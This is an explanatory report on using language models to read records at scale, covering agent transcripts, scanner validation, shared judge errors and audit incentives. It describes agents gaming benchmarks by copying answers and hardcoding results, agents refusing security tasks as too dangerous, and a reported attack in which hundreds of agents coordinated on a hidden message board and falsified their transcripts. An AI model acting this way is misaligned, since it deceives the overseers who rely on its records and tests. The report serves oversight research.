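There are serious objections to having people read even a sample of these conversations. Most users have never agreed to let a stranger read what they wrote about a divorce or an illness, and some might stop asking for help if they thought one would. Each new reader is another person who could leak a conversation, and a leak can't be undone. Some of the material is also distressing to read. And a few hundred conversations would almost certainly contain no example of the rarest and most dangerous misuse, so reading them would do little to help find it.

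Asking users for permission would answer the first objection but make the results somewhat less accurate, because people who volunteer may use a chatbot differently from those who refuse. Researchers could check for this by comparing Claude's totals for the two groups. They could also work on the company's premises and take away only their labels. Reading a few hundred conversations on those terms would be a small intrusion and would greatly strengthen the evidence for claims about how common something is. Without that reading, a figure such as Stanford's "more than half" is best treated as Claude's opinion of the conversations.

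## Finding misconduct and errors in the transcripts of AI agents

Privacy is less of an obstacle when researchers test AI agents, because the transcripts seldom contain a real user's private information. The main difficulty is length, since an agent can take thousands of steps to finish a task and any of them may contain the cause of a mistake.

### What a transcript contains

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it starts, including the task, the tools and the instructions. The instructions come from the model's developer, the designers of the test, and the scaffold, which is the software that connects the model to its tools.

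An AI agent runs in a loop. The model writes reasoning and calls a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The tool's result or error message goes back to the model, which chooses its next step. The outputs are the final answer and its grade.

An agent's transcript can be harder to understand than an email, which usually makes sense to someone who knows the people and the subject. A step in a transcript may make sense only to someone who has read an instruction from thousands of steps earlier, and much of the text in between is raw output from tools. Agents may also work in parallel, so the reason for one agent's action can be in another agent's transcript.

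Language models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. In the Hugging Face incident, many transcripts ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens.

An agent can break rules and still reach the correct result, so reading only the transcripts of failed tasks saves time but can miss misconduct. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a simulated airline customer with seven reservations who asked an agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and got a perfect score. The paper's software, AgentPex, found that the agent had broken a rule four times by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The agent had also never checked that the cancellations had gone through.

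Neither fault did harm in this case. But if a cancellation had failed without an error message, the agent would still have told the customer it had succeeded. AgentPex's findings also need checking, because it uses a language model to extract the rules and judge whether the agent followed them. By skipping the check, the agent departed from a plan that AgentPex had predicted for the task.

### The seven steps

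*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for reading transcripts in bulk. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several research organisations. The paper's main example is a test in which agents did worse than expected on computer-security challenges.

| Step | What the researchers did in the example |
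|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Set out to learn whether anything had made the scores misleading |
| 2. Prepare a database | Removed empty and incomplete runs and collected 1,247 transcripts from four models |
| 3. Explore the transcripts | Read some low-scoring runs and tried a keyword search |
| 4. Refine the question | Narrowed it to whether agents had refused the tasks |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Defined four kinds of response for a language model to identify |
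| 6. Validate the scanner | Compared its labels with a researcher's |
| 7. Use the results | Counted the refusals by each model |

The third step is the easiest to skip. When the researchers read some low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The low scores therefore reflected the agents' willingness to attempt the tasks as well as their skill. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

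The researchers first searched for refusals with the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed clear refusals that were worded differently, especially when the models came from different generations. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had the same problem when they searched for "accident". Keywords work much better for standard error messages, such as "command not found", because software produces the same wording every time.

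The researchers then wrote a scanner prompt that asked a language model to put each transcript in one of four categories:

- no refusal, if the agent made an honest attempt
- partial refusal, if it refused at some point but still made meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, if it avoided the task without saying so
- critical refusal, if it kept refusing and never attempted the task.

The scanner read each transcript to the end because an agent that refuses at first may comply later. Stopping at the first refusal would have cost less but would have confused partial refusals with critical ones. The researchers tried the scanner's prompt on ten transcripts and then on ten more. In some of these trials, the model continued the security challenge instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to make the classification task clear.

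Researchers have had scanners explain each label and cite the messages that support it, so that a person can check for invented evidence. Scanners can overlook details in the middle of a long text. Splitting the transcript helps when each part can be judged alone, but it doesn't suit a question about how an agent's behaviour changed over the whole run.

### Validating the scanner

A researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand to validate the scanner. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 at separating refusals from other responses. It chose the right category out of four for 99.0% of the transcripts, making about four mistakes.

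These results are excellent, but it is somewhat unclear what they measure. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner, then attribute the scores to Claude Sonnet 4. They also describe the validation set as 25% of the data, although 400 is nearly a third of 1,247. The choice of model matters because they advise elsewhere that a team should validate a scanner again whenever it changes the model.

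While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was impossible. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the scanner on the same validation set. Like the prompts in LLM review, a revised definition needs testing on unfamiliar transcripts, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend holding out a separate set for this.

One person supplied all the labels, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. For more subjective questions, such as whether an agent was deceptive, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several labelers, ideally without showing them the scanner's answers.

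The validation set should include examples of every category and transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Otherwise nobody can tell how much the scanner missed. But a balanced set can make precision look too high. For example, if a scanner catches 95% of refusals and wrongly flags 2% of other transcripts, its precision will be about 98% on a validation set that is half refusals, but only about 32% on a full collection that is 1% refusals.

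The last step is to relate the labels to the test results. Suppose agents succeed in 10% of runs with a refusal and 50% of runs without one. The risk ratio is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2, so success is a fifth as likely in runs with a refusal. This doesn't prove that refusals lowered the scores, because agents may refuse more often on hard tasks that they would have failed anyway. Researchers could test this by rerunning those tasks with a prompt that makes refusals less likely.

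Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of this advice comes from informal experiments. Researchers still don't know how large a validation set should be, how much a scanner's answers vary between runs, or how quickly its accuracy falls as transcripts get longer.

### Shortcuts and costly mistakes

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The researchers used Docent, a tool that applies language models to transcripts, to search a subset of the runs for shortcuts, broken instructions and other faults.

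In eight cases on a web research benchmark, an agent located the published answers instead of working them out. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Other agents used the wrong credit card to book flights. Pass-or-fail grading gives the same score of zero to an agent that gives up and one that leaks a customer's card details.

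Reading the transcripts also revealed that a scaffold for an airline benchmark included actual test tasks among its worked examples, so agents had seen some of the tasks in advance. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results.

Kapoor and colleagues manually checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged. This check can measure precision but not recall, so the eight cases of copied answers are best read as a minimum. The same limit applies to their finding that agents broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks on two benchmarks.

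### The flawed airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues found that reading transcripts can also show when a test understates what agents can do. They studied τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and follows a written policy. They measured the share of tasks that an agent would complete correctly in all five of five attempts.

They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. They then gave two language models the transcripts of failed runs, the airline's policy and the official answers, and asked whether each failure was due to a flaw in the benchmark. Finally, people checked the tasks.

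They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The average agent's score of 20.8% on all 50 tasks equals about 10.4 tasks, and its score of 40.0% on the 25 left after the researchers removed the flawed ones equals 10. The average agent had therefore reliably completed almost none of the flawed tasks. However, the researchers had used low success rates to look for flaws. If they wrongly removed some tasks that were merely difficult, the corrected score is too high.

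A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks. The table shows how the Amazon review and the two language models scored against the judgement of Kirgis and colleagues. The overlaps are calculated from their counts.

| Reviewer | Tasks marked as flawed | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon team | 24 | 80% | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 92% | 66% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 96% | 73% | 71% |

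Sonnet agreed with Kirgis and colleagues about as closely as the Amazon team did. But both models too often attributed problems to the benchmark. If the researchers had accepted GPT-5's answers without checking, they would have discarded 12 tasks that they considered sound. The models' recall may also be high partly because people made the final judgements after the models had produced an initial list.

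In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. The transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar.

### How much proof a finding needs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the burden of proof for an analysis depends on its purpose. Suppose a scanner flags 40 of 10,000 transcripts as cases in which a coding agent deleted a database, and a person confirms four of them. Those four are enough to show that the agent is unsafe to leave alone with a database. The 36 false alarms take time to read but do not weaken the finding. A scanner for this purpose should flag doubtful cases too, because a missed deletion matters more than a false alarm.

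Four confirmed cases are not enough to establish a rate. The estimate also has to account for the cases that the scanner missed:

true number of cases ≈ number flagged × precision ÷ recall

The scanner flagged 40 deletions with 10% precision, so if its recall is 50%, the estimated true number is 40 × 10% ÷ 50%, or eight. Comparing two models requires the scanner's precision and recall for each one. A scanner that recognises one model's style of refusal better than another's will make the first model appear to refuse more often, even if both refuse equally often.

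One objection is that this only moves the problem, since researchers who don't trust a model to act must now trust a model to read. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, and the refusal scanner supports it. But the airline results show that a model can still make mistakes when reading if the question requires judgement, even with detailed instructions.

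### Reading the Hugging Face records

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face posed this problem on a much larger scale. Wijk and colleagues had two main sets of records. One was a copy of an unsanctioned message board that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used. It held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of encoded files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was the set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

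The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research, also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run new tests on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.

The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can show how the attack happened but not what share of the agents took part. After the investigators pointed out the gaps in their data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board, some of which the investigators already had. They concluded from the fuller records that roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

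They tested how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set captured only a little over 90% of that activity. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. If they had traced 92 of the messages, for example, the 95% confidence interval would be about 85% to 96%.

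Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, which is less than it takes to read one transcript of three million tokens. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, therefore did most of the reading, often by directing other agents. They searched for patterns and selected a small number of passages for people to examine. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, in which they often failed to highlight the most important findings.

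People checked what they could and caught some serious errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

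The results also depended on the definitions used. A scan based on a narrow reading of the question found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier scans with looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of tampering, gave a figure of around 50%.

Some agents falsified the recorded results of their own commands. A scan found this in 96 transcripts, or about 7%, but missed at least one case the investigators already knew of. All the falsified results they found were small, obvious tests. An investigator who relies on such a transcript is in a similar position to Parmalat's auditors, whose request to the bank passed through the company's own post room. Investigators could partly check the transcripts by comparing them with what the agents posted on the message board.

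Some of the report's findings need more evidence than others. A few confirmed examples are enough to show that agents falsified records. Wijk and colleagues also report that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people and that none tried to alert a human to the misconduct. These findings depend on how much the scans missed. The scan for agents that considered alerting someone returned ten results, of which three to six were real, but these figures don't show how many cases it overlooked. The investigators acknowledge that their scans could not rule out a few much clearer cases of deception.

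They also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board or hidden more sophisticated tampering, though they thought it unlikely that the board had been materially altered. They did not establish why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. Other questions were outside the agreed scope, including how training had produced this behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

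Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts created a conflict of interest, because it was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Having another developer's model reread a random sample of the transcripts would have removed this conflict. People would still have had to resolve disagreements between the two models, and both models could have been wrong even where they agreed.

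## Checking a machine reader against human judgement

Having a second language model recheck the first costs far less than having people do it, but it adds assurance only if the second model would catch the first one's mistakes. Models trained on much the same text may make many of the same mistakes, so even if the two agree on nearly every record, the review may not have passed an independent check.

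### The circularity argument

Researchers who study search engines have argued over this problem since they began using language models to judge relevance. For one of TREC's 2024 exercises, Upadhyay and colleagues scored 75 entries with UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant each passage is to a query. They compared the resulting ranking with one based on human grades and concluded that UMBRELA's grades could replace the human ones.

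They relied on Kendall's tau, which compares how two tables order each pair of entries:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical tables have a tau of 1 and reversed tables a tau of −1. Upadhyay and colleagues found a tau of 0.89, which means that only about one pair in 18 was ordered differently in the two tables.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) replied in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that weak entries can inflate this figure, because any judge can tell them from strong ones. Among the top 20 entries, tau was 0.51 and the tables ordered nearly one pair in four differently. Only 27 queries had human grades, so chance may explain some of these differences.

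Critics of machine grading mainly object that grading a passage for relevance is the same task as ranking it. If a search system ranks passages with a language model and a similar model grades the results, a high grade may show only that the two models agree. One team deliberately exploited this by submitting an entry ranked by GPT-4o's relevance judgements. The entry placed fifth when graded by UMBRELA, an automated grader, and 28th when graded by humans.

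Clarke and Dietz also simulated a contest in which every entry used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results. The reordering improved the results by the human grades, so UMBRELA worked well for ranking, but its grades were no longer useful for evaluating the entries. Tau fell from about 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 entries. It was −0.40 among the top five, which means that UMBRELA's grades and the human grades put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Twelve entries scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades.

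A document review has the same problem if one language model labels the documents and another supplies the reference judgement. If neither model connects "Heron" with the prepay deal, both will reject the Heron emails, and the team will count those emails as correct rejections. Estimated recall could then reach 100% even though the review missed every Heron email.

### Why machine labels can still rank systems well

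Other evidence is more favourable. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of machine labels for the same 4,423 pairs of queries and passages. They used each set to rank the systems from a 2023 TREC exercise and compared that ranking with the one from human labels, finding tau values from 0.83 to 0.95. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite a tau of 0.90 between rankings based on two separate sets of human labels, so by that measure the better machine labels do as well as a second group of people.

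The machines did much worse on individual labels. The highest Cohen's kappa between any of the 42 sets and the human grades was 0.29. When Rahmani and colleagues reduced the four grades to two, the highest kappa was still 0.43, compared with 0.52 between the two sets of human labels.

Both results can be true because a ranking averages thousands of labels, and errors that raise every system's score equally leave the order unchanged. Language models tend to overrate relevance: in three years of TREC data, UMBRELA graded 3,063 passages as perfectly relevant, while people gave that grade to 2,429. A model that overrates evenly can still identify the best of several search engines, but a lawyer or an auditor usually needs to know how many records are relevant and how many the review missed. Ranking past systems correctly also doesn't answer the circularity objection, which is about systems that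 rank with the same kind of model as the judge.

### A test with rankings built from human grades

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, measured how much language-model judges favour language-model rankers. They took 97 queries from two TREC exercises, retrieved 100 passages for each with a keyword method called BM25, and had several language models reorder the passages. For comparison, they built a "perfect" ranking by sorting the same passages by their human grades, then made worse versions by swapping good results with bad ones.

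The table shows some of the scores for the 2019 queries. A score of 1 would mean that the best passages came first. The perfect ranking scores below 1 because the keyword search missed some good passages.

| Ranking | Scored with human grades | Scored by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Perfect, with the first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
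| RankT5, another language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored every language-model ranking above the perfect one, in both years.

Part of this result follows from the design, because a ranking sorted by human grades is bound to do best when the same grades score it. The experiment therefore shows that each kind of judge gives higher scores to rankings that agree with its own grades, and Balog and colleagues assume that the human grades are correct. That assumption is reasonable for a search engine, which exists to serve people, and for a lawsuit, where lawyers and the court decide what a request covers.

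Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded the rewritten versions no higher than the originals. They tested only this pair of models, but the result suggests that the bias came from shared judgements of relevance, not from the style of the text.

### Whether written reasons are good evidence

A team might try to avoid the problem by checking a model's reasons as well as its labels. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested whether models pick out the right parts of a relevant document. They used 10,329 Wikipedia articles that people had judged relevant to a query, highlighting every passage that answered it. The models extracted the relevant text from each article, and the researchers compared the extracts with the highlighting.

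In one setup, people had highlighted about 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini extracted (its precision), and the extracts covered about 72% of all the highlighted text. The model did worse when the relevant text was scattered through an article. In another setup, its precision was 62% for articles with a single highlighted passage and 50% for those with several. Models also did poorly at finding a short relevant passage in a long article, which is often what a reviewer most needs.

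GPT-4.1-mini rarely invented text. On one set of queries, 89% of its extracts had fewer than 100 characters that were missing from the article. Software that checks whether each quotation exists would therefore have passed most of these extracts, including those that quoted the wrong passage.

These models are small, and newer ones may do better. Saha and colleagues also had little data on how closely two people's highlighting would match, so a second person might not have scored much above 62%.

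Written reasons help most with false alarms, because a person can check whether the quoted passage supports the label. They help much less with missed records. A model can't quote a passage it overlooked, so its reasons for rejecting a record give little clue to what it missed.

### How far models share errors

Using models from different developers solves less of the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

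Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A better checker makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are more likely to match another good model's. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same answers.

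Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6.

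All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time. People also disagreed about many of these items, so models may err together less often on clearer questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a panel of ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

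Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of records as relevant or irrelevant. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of records, and 1.2% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, both would be wrong on 4.5% of records, and 5% of the agreed labels would be wrong. Keeping only the agreed labels would then halve the error rate instead of cutting it to about an eighth.

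Disagreements between the models are more useful. In this example they would disagree on 11% of records, and a person who settled all of those correctly would fix just over half of the first model's errors. But reviewing only the disagreements would miss the 4.5% of records that both models got wrong.

When several models agree with each other and disagree with a person, the person may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a test of more than 12,000 questions in which all 37 models failed the same 160. Flaws in the test caused some of this agreement. A second model can therefore help a team find human labels worth rechecking.

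### Anchoring a machine review in a human sample

People don't need to reread everything to make a check independent. They can label a random sample and use it to correct the machine's total. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) credits this method, called prediction-powered inference, to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. With each label counted as 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant, the formula is:

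estimated rate = machine's rate on all records + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

Suppose a machine reader flags 20,000 of 1,000,000 records, or 2.0%. People then read 2,000 random records without seeing the machine's labels.

| | Machine flagged | Machine did not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human flagged | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Human did not flag | 15 | 1,955 | 1,970 |
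| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Records on which the machine and the human agree add nothing to the correction. Each of the 15 records that only the machine flagged counts as −1, and each of the 5 that only the human flagged counts as +1. The average correction across the 2,000 records is −10 ÷ 2,000, or −0.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimated rate to 1.5%, or 15,000 records.

The margin of error at 95% confidence is

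1.96 × √( (d − b²) / n )

where d is the share of the sample on which the labels differ (1%), b is the average difference (−0.5%) and n is the sample size. It comes to 0.44 points, which puts the rate between about 1.06% and 1.94%. The machine's own figure of 2.0% falls just outside that range.

Multiplying the number of flagged records by the machine's precision and dividing by its recall, as in the transcript example, also gives 15,000. But *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the prediction-powered method doesn't require separate estimates of the machine's error rates.

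The human labels alone, with 30 relevant records out of 2,000, would also have given 1.5%, with a margin of 0.53 points. To narrow the margin to 0.44 points without the machine, people would have had to read about 2,960 records. The million machine labels therefore improved the estimate of the rate as much as about 960 more human labels would have. The machine is still essential for finding the relevant records, but most of the information about how many there are comes from the human labels.

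In this example, adding machine labels was worth having 1.48 times as many human labels, close to the average of 1.57 reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

When relevant records are rare, the machine's labels multiply the value of the human sample by roughly the number of relevant records in the sample divided by the number of disagreements, which here is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. For a multiplier of ten, the machine and human labels could disagree on only about three of the 2,000 records.

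A poor machine reader can even make the estimate worse. If the machine had flagged only 15 of the 30 relevant records along with 25 irrelevant ones, the 40 disagreements would have produced a margin of 0.62 points. The team would have done better to ignore the machine. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns against assuming that extra machine labels cannot hurt. A refinement called PPI++ gives unreliable machine labels less weight. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that PPI++ brought only a marginal improvement in a test where machine and human preferences were weakly correlated.

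### What breaks the anchor

The correction depends on a sample that includes records the machine rejected. Teams are often tempted to check only flagged records, because reading the others turns up few relevant ones. Suppose people read 2,000 of the 20,000 flagged records and find that 62.5% are relevant. They would estimate 12,500 relevant records, with a margin of error of about 420, but that estimate would leave out about 2,500 relevant records that the machine missed. Reading all 20,000 flagged records would not reveal those either.

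A better plan is to sample the two groups separately. If people read 400 flagged records and 1,600 unflagged ones, they might find 250 relevant records in the first sample and 4 in the second. These counts scale up to estimates of 12,500 and 2,450 relevant records. The margin of error on the total would be roughly 2,600, compared with 4,400 for a simple random sample that takes the same amount of reading.

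Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, can also distort the human labels in the sample. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers on subjective labelling tasks. Seeing a language model's suggestions did not make them faster, but it made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher on some categories when the researchers scored it against these labels instead of labels from unaided workers.

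Experts are susceptible to a model's suggestions too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labelling topics agreed with a model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they could see its suggestions. Some of those suggestions may have corrected human mistakes, but the new labels can't be used to tell how many, because they are no longer an independent check on the model.

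In the worked example, suppose the checkers had seen the machine's labels and accepted 16 of the 20 they would otherwise have rejected. That might leave three records that only the machine flagged and one that only a human did. The estimate would then be 1.9% with a margin of 0.2 points, a range that excludes the 1.5% that blind checkers found. Deferring to the machine makes the estimate less accurate while making it look more precise, so the checkers need to work blind, as they did under Judge Gilbert's protocol.

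The method also assumes that the checkers are right. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that expert ratings remain the standard for judgements on matters such as safety and mental health. Suppose that in 20 of the 2,000 sampled records, an AI agent hid a fault in its code, and both the machine and the checker miss this. The true rate is then 2.5%, but because their labels agree on all 20, the estimate stays at 1.5% with the same margin.

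More checkers of the same ability would not help find the hidden faults. A specialist with time to run the code might find them, but might have time for only 500 records. The margin of error would then be about twice as wide, but the estimate would include the hidden faults.

Rare records are a harder problem, because a random sample of 2,000 from a million will probably contain none of them. If the sample also contained no disagreements, as it might well, the formula would give a margin of zero. To avoid this false precision, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests adding two imaginary records to the sample, one that the machine wrongly flagged and one that it missed. The margin then becomes about 0.14 percentage points, or 1,400 records, so if the machine had flagged 12 critical records, the team could estimate the total only as 12, plus or minus 1,400.

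An author who knows a machine will read a record can also write it to sway the machine's answer. If only a handful of records are written this way, a random sample is unlikely to include any of them.

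## Who may read the records, and who answers for mistakes

Blind human review of a sample can expose a poor machine reader only if someone with no stake in the result has access to the records. In lawsuits, company audits and AI development, the organisation under scrutiny usually holds the records. The three settings differ in who else can read them and who suffers if the review misses something.

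| | Lawsuit | Audit of a listed company | AI developer's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | The producing party | The company | Usually the developer |
| Who chooses the machine reader | The producing party | The auditor | Often the developer, which may also supply the model |
| Who can demand a second reading | The opponent, if a judge agrees | The audit regulator | An evaluator whose contract allows it, or an authority with legal power to obtain the logs |
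| Who pays | Usually the producing party | The company | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders |
| Who is liable for a miss | The party and the lawyer who signed, if the search was unreasonable | The audit firm, and sometimes individual auditors | The developer, if the fault causes harm that existing law covers |

### Motive, payment and liability

In a lawsuit, the requesting party gains from every gap it finds, so it will look hard for them. But a judge may refuse to let it examine the search itself. The producing party normally pays for searching its own files, which gives it a reason to search less.

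Courts can impose heavy penalties when a serious omission comes to light. In the Qualcomm case, the magistrate judge ordered the company to pay about $8.6 million towards Broadcom's legal costs. She also sanctioned six of Qualcomm's outside lawyers, but in 2010, after a further hearing, she decided against punishing them because she found no bad faith.

A financial auditor depends on fees from the company it audits, and American law tries to offset that conflict of interest. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors, not the managers who prepared the accounts, hires the auditor. The audit firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest firms every year and can discipline them. The firm must also keep its working papers for seven years so that an inspector can retrace what the auditor did.

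These rules don't prevent failure, but they do penalize it. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. The fine was tiny compared with the missing money, and the ban probably did EY more harm.

An AI developer can hold the logs, build the system that produced them and supply the model used to review them, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation. The outside investigators had no licence they could lose for missing something important, and no regulator inspects such work.

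Liability gives an organisation little reason to read its records carefully unless someone is likely to discover what it missed. Suppose an organisation can spend $500,000 on a second reading that would catch a serious fault, or skip it and pay a $10 million penalty if outsiders find the fault later. If outsiders have a 2% chance of finding it, the expected penalty is $200,000, and skipping the second reading is cheaper. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty is $2 million, and the second reading costs less. A large fine can therefore achieve less than a modest one combined with a right for outsiders to inspect the records.

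### Whether auditing becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that more auditing may produce little except paperwork. By then, auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management.

Power starts from the difficulty of judging an audit. A clean opinion looks the same whether the auditor worked hard or barely looked, and outsiders usually learn the difference only after a collapse. Auditors also can't watch everything an organisation does, so they examine its systems of control. In a hospital, they might check that doctors have signed the treatment review forms, but not whether the treatment was any good.

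Organisations learn to supply what auditors look for. Sometimes a few specialists keep the auditors satisfied while everyone else works as before, which Power called decoupling. In other cases the audit changes the work, because staff concentrate on what they can document. Failed audits do little to weaken faith in auditing, because the public usually responds by demanding more of it.

Critics replied that Power used one word for very different kinds of checking and offered little evidence of how often audits fail to change conduct. In two later field experiments, audits did change conduct. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some learned that they would certainly get a government audit, while the rest faced the usual 4% chance of one. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate their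 actual cost. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that changed auditors' incentives. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

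The experiments show that auditing is not always a ritual. They count less against Power's complaint about procedures, because in both cases someone measured the road or the smoke directly. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is to read the transcripts of what they did and compare them with outside records, in case the transcripts are false. Confirming that the developer has a monitoring policy is much more like checking the hospital's forms.

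### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, as in the Hugging Face attack. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. The first reason is hard to dispute, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do this kind of work.

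The second point also partly answers Power. An evaluator who checks a procedure and finds that a monitor never covered half of the company's agents has learned something important, though it would be dangerous to check only the procedure.

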